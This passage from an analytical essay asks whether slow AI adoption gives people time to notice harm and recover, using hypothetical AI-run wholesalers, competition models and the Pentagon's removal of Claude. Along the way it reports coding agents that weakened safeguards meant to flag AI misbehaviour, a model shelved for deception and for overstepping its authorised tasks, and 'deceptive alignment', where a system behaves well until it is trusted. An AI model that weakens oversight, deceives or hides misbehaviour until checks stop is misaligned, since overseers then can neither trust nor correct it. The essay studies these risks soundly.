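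If agents speed up AI research, the same adoption delay leaves everyone else further behind the newest models. If developers released new models twice as often, Alder's system would be about twice as many models behind, even though Alder took no longer to adopt them.

Giving agents access to a company's own code also has risks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. At an ordinary firm, people who had no part in making a supplier's product review its security, but an AI company that tests its own model on its own systems has to deliberately arrange for an independent review.

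### New firms built around AI

A company founded this year can organise itself around AI from the start. It can keep its records in one format, and it has no existing jobs to change. Builders of new factories had the same advantage in adopting electric motors. Genewein and colleagues expect much of the mental work that AI can do today to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. If they are right, a founder could buy work that used to require a whole department.

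But a new firm starts without customers or a reputation, and the AI-run businesses that Andon Labs tracked sold almost nothing. A start-up that wanted to harm Birch by signing up its oven maker would have to persuade the maker to promise a year's output to a company with no trading history.

Firms with human founders have done better. In *Starting Up AI* (2024), Emin Dinlersoz, Can Dogan and Nikolas Zolas studied applications to start a business in the United States from 2004 to 2023. Applicants who planned to develop or use AI were more likely than others to end up employing people. Their firms had higher revenue and paid better wages, but they were no more productive per worker and were less likely to survive. Most of these firms started before AI agents worked well, and many of them sold AI, so the results don't establish how well a wholesaler built around agents would do. They do suggest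 that having no old routines doesn't guarantee success.

### How competition could shorten the average delay

New or fast-adopting firms could still change an industry even if slow firms don't speed up. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made the general argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), calling it *military–economic adaptationism*. People can use a technology in many ways, but they also compete for customers and territory. Groups whose choices make them richer or stronger tend to grow, while the others copy them, fall behind or disappear. Over time, this competition can push technology in a direction that nobody chose. Dafoe has since joined Google DeepMind and contributed to *From AGI to ASI*.

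The average delay in adopting AI systems can fall even if slow organisations don't copy fast ones, because fast ones can replace them. Suppose half of all wholesale trade goes to firms that take six months to adopt a new AI system, and half to firms that take eighteen. The average delay, weighted by sales, is twelve months. If the fast firms' sales grow by 20% a year and the slow firms' sales shrink by 10%, the fast firms will have about 70% of the trade after three years. The average delay will have fallen to about nine and a half months, even though each firm takes as long as before.

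An equation published in 1970 by George Price, who studied evolution, gives the change over one year:

change in average delay = cov(*w*, *L*) / *w̄*.

*L* is a firm's delay, *w* is the factor by which its sales grow, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance cov(*w*, *L*) is negative when slower firms grow less. In the example it is −0.9 and *w̄* is 1.05, so the average delay falls by 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86 months, in the first year. If a law held every firm to the same delay, or customers didn't care how quickly a wholesaler adopted AI, the covariance would be zero and the average would not change.

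Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. The shops that stayed open hardly improved. Many of the new shops belonged to large national chains. An established company can therefore escape its old routines by opening a new branch, and the firm that displaces Birch is more likely to be a big competitor's new division than a three-person startup using a chatbot.

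### Why slow organisations survive

But inefficient firms often last a long time. *What Determines Productivity?* (Chad Syverson, 2011) reports that among American factories in the same narrow industry, one at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Such a large gap would be hard to explain if competition quickly removed the least productive factories.

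Weak competition is one reason a firm can survive slow adoption. A water company with a local monopoly won't lose its customers by adopting AI ten years late. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) scored management practices at medium-sized manufacturers in four countries and found that very badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak.

Regulation can also protect slow firms, since a start-up can't open a bank or a hospital without a licence. Regulators can stop a fast firm that is already operating, as when the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence.

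Customers may also prefer an organisation they have trusted for years, and an established firm can afford to keep that trust by compensating them after a disaster. Binance promised to repay everyone whose funds the hackers had stolen, but few new exchanges could afford to repay their customers after losing billions.

Some firms survive because others subsidize them. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) estimated that in the early 2000s Japanese banks were using unusually cheap loans to keep about 30% of the listed firms in several industries, including wholesaling, in business.

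States keep armies going in a similar way. An army that adopts AI slowly doesn't go bankrupt, and few countries have ceased to exist through conquest since 1945, as Tanisha Fazal documents in *State Death* (2007). The replacement of slow armies by faster ones is therefore a poor explanation for why armed forces speed up adoption. They are more likely to do so because they copy or fear a rival, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

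Hasty firms can also lose out in competition. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update, and another trading firm took it over the following year. But competition does not remove a firm whose haste harms only its rivals. Neither wholesaler has a monopoly or a licence to protect it, so the average delay could fall fairly quickly in a trade like theirs.

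## Would a slower contest be easier to recover from?

Competition may shorten the delay, but in most trades some delay will probably last for years. That could give people time to notice that a contest between AI systems is doing harm, stop it and repair the damage. But in that time they could also become so dependent on the systems that stopping the contest becomes impractical.

### What people could do with the time

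If Alder's system could sign only one exclusive contract a quarter, Birch would have three months to respond to each one. Legislators need longer, and the EU has postponed some AI rules it had already passed. A contest that lasted only a few weeks would be over before any parliament had discussed it.

Slow adoption also leaves some organisations without AI, so researchers can compare them with those that use it, as Assad, Clark and colleagues did with German petrol stations. Nobody could make this comparison for Germany's noon rule, because it covered every station at once. If every wholesaler adopted an AI buyer in the same month and small firms then began to close, it would be hard to tell whether AI or a weak economy was the cause.

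Rival hosts may also check each other. Birch has a strong reason to watch Alder's system and report anything illegal it does. If Alder's system breaks down, restaurants can buy their ovens from Birch. This works best when the hosts use different models, because a single fault could stop both firms at once if they rent the same one.

However, a slower contest takes longer to notice. Suppose an authority counts independent wholesalers every month, and AI contests reduce the number by a steady *b* a month on top of random variation that is independent from month to month. The time needed to detect the decline is then proportional to *b* to the power −2/3. If the contest runs at half speed, detection takes about 1.6 times as long, but the total decline by then is only about 80% as large (0.5 × 1.6).

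This modestly favours slowness, but it assumes that somebody is counting. It also leaves out dependence. If Alder's buyers lose their skills at the same rate in both cases, then in the slower case they have had 60% longer to lose them by the time the authority notices anything.

### Companies that nobody can switch off

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that speed matters less than people tend to think. He imagines a "production web" of automated companies. Firms buy software to assist their managers, which ends up doing most of the managers' work. Firms that keep people in charge respond more slowly and fall behind. The automated firms, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with each other, and each roughly aims to produce as much as it can.

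For a long time, this looks like success. Goods are cheap, so courts that judge competition by its effect on consumers find no harm. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on these companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

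Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with their customers, and it ends the same way. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue whichever people, firms or machines carry out each step. In his everyday example, one member of a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going, and that person catches up. He thinks such processes can arise whether the organisations involved move quickly or slowly. If a regulator switched off Alder's system, every other wholesaler would still be under the same pressure, and one of them would probably soon do what Alder had been doing.

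The story is an illustration, and parts of it are doubtful. It assumes that AI can run a mine or a building firm almost alone, and that governments fail to catch up over many years. In one version, countries with strict rules must relax them or become less important. Competition replaces slow shops with faster ones, but it rarely removes slow states.

Critch thinks speed matters in war, because a slow war gives people more chances to make peace. But he also describes two countries that order their officers to retaliate as soon as a warning system reports an attack. A false alarm then starts a catastrophic war, even though people were involved throughout. Requiring a person's approval adds very little time for recovery if that person has standing orders to give it.

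### Losing influence one sensible step at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people might lose the means to recover. They argue that governments and companies serve people tolerably well partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies in much the same way. Workers' pay has been about 60% of American output for over a century, so most people's influence over the economy depends on it.

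Nobody has to plan this, and each AI system can do exactly what its host asked. Alder's directors might replace one buyer with AI because it is cheaper, and then another because the first replacement went well. No step along the way is an obvious time to raise the alarm, but ten years later nobody at Alder can buy an oven without the system, and the employees who might have objected or gone on strike have left.

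Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions would keep each other in check. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government for their income, and it would no longer need their taxes. The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying. Economic growth might hide all this, because people can become richer while losing their say in what happens.

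The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every kind of work, but most firms in the surveys by the Census Bureau and by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the longer term, though, a slow pace would not help much, because people recover from a crisis partly by noticing it, and a slow one is harder to notice.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in gradual scenarios like this one, each change makes the next one worse while people mostly look on. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently, because the EU protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly. One country's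 mistakes could then serve as a warning to others.

If Jedlička is right, slow adoption helps because people need time to organise resistance. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. That bloc could grow the longer adoption goes on. Jedlička also warns that resistance could turn violent, so people trying to end a contest between AI systems might end up fighting each other.

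### Faults that no single host can find

Alder can test its own system indefinitely and still learn little about how it will behave among others. Besides conflict and collusion, Hammond and colleagues describe *miscoordination*, in which systems with compatible goals get in each other's way. In one of their case studies, AI drivers that haven't practised together fail to coordinate. Their risk factors include network effects, selection pressures and unstable dynamics, all of which arise between systems.

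*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws the consequence for testing: safety tests on one agent can't predict cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others. A simple model shows why slow adoption might give misleading reassurance here. Suppose each error at one firm causes, on average, *k* more errors at the firms connected to it. As long as *k* is below 1, one initial error leads to an average total of

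1/(1 − *k*) errors.

At *k* = 0.5 the average total is two, and at *k* = 0.9 it is ten. At *k* = 1 or above, it has no limit in this model. If firms connect their systems a few at a time, *k* might rise slowly for years while cascades stay small, and then a few more connections could make them severe. An authority that measured *k* could act in time, but no single host has the data to measure it or much reason to do so.

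### Adoption as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful because they see adoption as a safety test. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that organisations will let an AI system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes orders so literally would therefore never reach a position where it could do great harm.

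Checking orders during a slow rollout should work well against clumsy systems. If Alder checks 1,000 randomly chosen small orders and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that the system misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such orders. A slow rollout allows more checks, which lowers that limit.

But the limit applies only to small orders. A misaligned system might behave well to keep its position, and wait until it had more power. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 systems are faithful, 10 are clumsy and 10 are waiting to be trusted. A long trial removes the clumsy ones, so the share that are waiting rises from 10% to 11% (10 of the remaining 90). Doubling the length of the trial wouldn't remove them, because they behave well for as long as it lasts.

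Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model. Alder's £5,000 limit on orders is one of these external defences, and it works even if nobody knows the system's goals.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports them up to a point. OpenAI shelved it because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI caught the problem before any customer had the model, and accepted a commercial cost. However,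 this is evidence only about a model that failed its tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a customer can't tell from the release alone whether a newer model deceives less or hides its deception better.

Adoption can also fail as a test when a system has not been pretending to be honest. In December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). A system could therefore order ovens honestly for a year and then mislead the supplier in its first negotiation over an exclusive contract, because its training had not carried over to that situation.

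Alder could reduce this risk by having the system draft large contracts for a long time while a person checked every one. That would be a fair test of how the system handles large contracts, but it still wouldn't detect one that waits until the checking stops to behave differently. Alder may also be unwilling to wait that long if Birch has already started signing.

### Seven months to remove Claude

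The routines that slow a host's adoption of an AI system also slow the system's removal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented example. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept military use of Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

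On 27 February, Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out, Fortune (2026) reported. The war with Iran began the next day, and Maven was reportedly still running Claude.

On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence came first, and contractors also had to certify that they had complied. The Pentagon allowed for exemptions after the deadline (Alper, 2026). The deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September, and a second memo in April pushed it back again (Breaking Defense, 2026).

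Replacing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a specialist who had helped the military adopt chatbots estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. An official called the change wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

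The work went faster than that estimate. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, a little over seven months after Trump's order, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

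Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts. In August, a California judge found that labelling the company a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate law. A host can usually stop using a product, but a government that wants to remove it from other organisations should expect a legal challenge.

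Conditions for removal were nearly ideal. The president ordered it, the Pentagon had plenty of money, and several competing companies were ready to supply replacements. Few firms would have all these advantages. Alder might have nobody to spare for the work, and its contract with the vendor might run for another two years.

The Pentagon also replaced one company's AI with other companies' AI, which is much easier than doing without AI. Michael called it a mistake to have depended on a single model. Having several protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a fault they all share. If alignment training generalises poorly at Anthropic, it may do so at other companies too, in which case the Pentagon would have to fall back on software without AI, such as Excel.

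However, the Pentagon removed Claude because the supplier insisted on limits that the Pentagon rejected, not because the model had done harm. The ability to replace a dangerous system quickly can also be used to replace a careful supplier.

### Nineteen days in June

A government can act much faster by going to the supplier. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal did not have to wait for customers who rented those models to retrain staff or certify a replacement.

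Stopping a system this way is quick because the supplier controls access to it, but this method doesn't work for models that anyone can download. It also cuts off harmless users along with harmful ones. If hospitals and power companies depended on a model, a government might hesitate to withdraw it even with good reason, and would face growing pressure to restore it if it did.

Withdrawing a model is also only part of recovery. If Alder's system had spent a year signing contracts that committed oven makers to Alder, cutting off the model would prevent new contracts but leave the old ones in force. Alder would also have to find people who could do the system's work. The June episode lasted nineteen days, which is short enough for most firms to manage with an older model or a competitor's, so it is weak evidence about how they would cope with a permanent loss.

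### Removal against dependence

Removing an AI system takes longer when more processes depend on it. Suppose Alder connects *g* processes a month to its AI system, notices a serious problem after *T* months, and can then move *r* processes a month to people or to another system. If it stops making new connections at once, removal takes *gT*/*r* months. If other departments keep connecting *g* processes a month, removal takes *gT*/(*r* − *g*) months when *r* is larger than *g*, and otherwise never finishes.

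With two new connections a month, Alder has 24 after a year. If it can move four a month, removal takes six months with a freeze on new connections and twelve without one. If it can move only two a month, removal takes a year with a freeze and never finishes without one.

Slow adoption helps by keeping *g* low. But *r* tends to fall over time, as the people who remember the old way of working leave or forget it. If Alder notices the problem only after three years, it has 72 processes to move. If it can by then move only one a month, it needs six years, even with a freeze. A delay therefore improves the chance of recovery only if somebody is watching for harm, has the authority to order a freeze, and can remove the system faster than dependence on it grows.

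Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction for society as a whole. Delegating a great deal to AI doesn't necessarily mean people have lost control, because they may still have real decision rights, workable replacements and institutions that can change the arrangement. Any of these can exist on paper after it has stopped working. Alder's directors could test for this by switching the system off for a week every year and counting how many orders still go out. A competition authority can't run that test on a whole trade, and at present it usually doesn't know which firms use AI.
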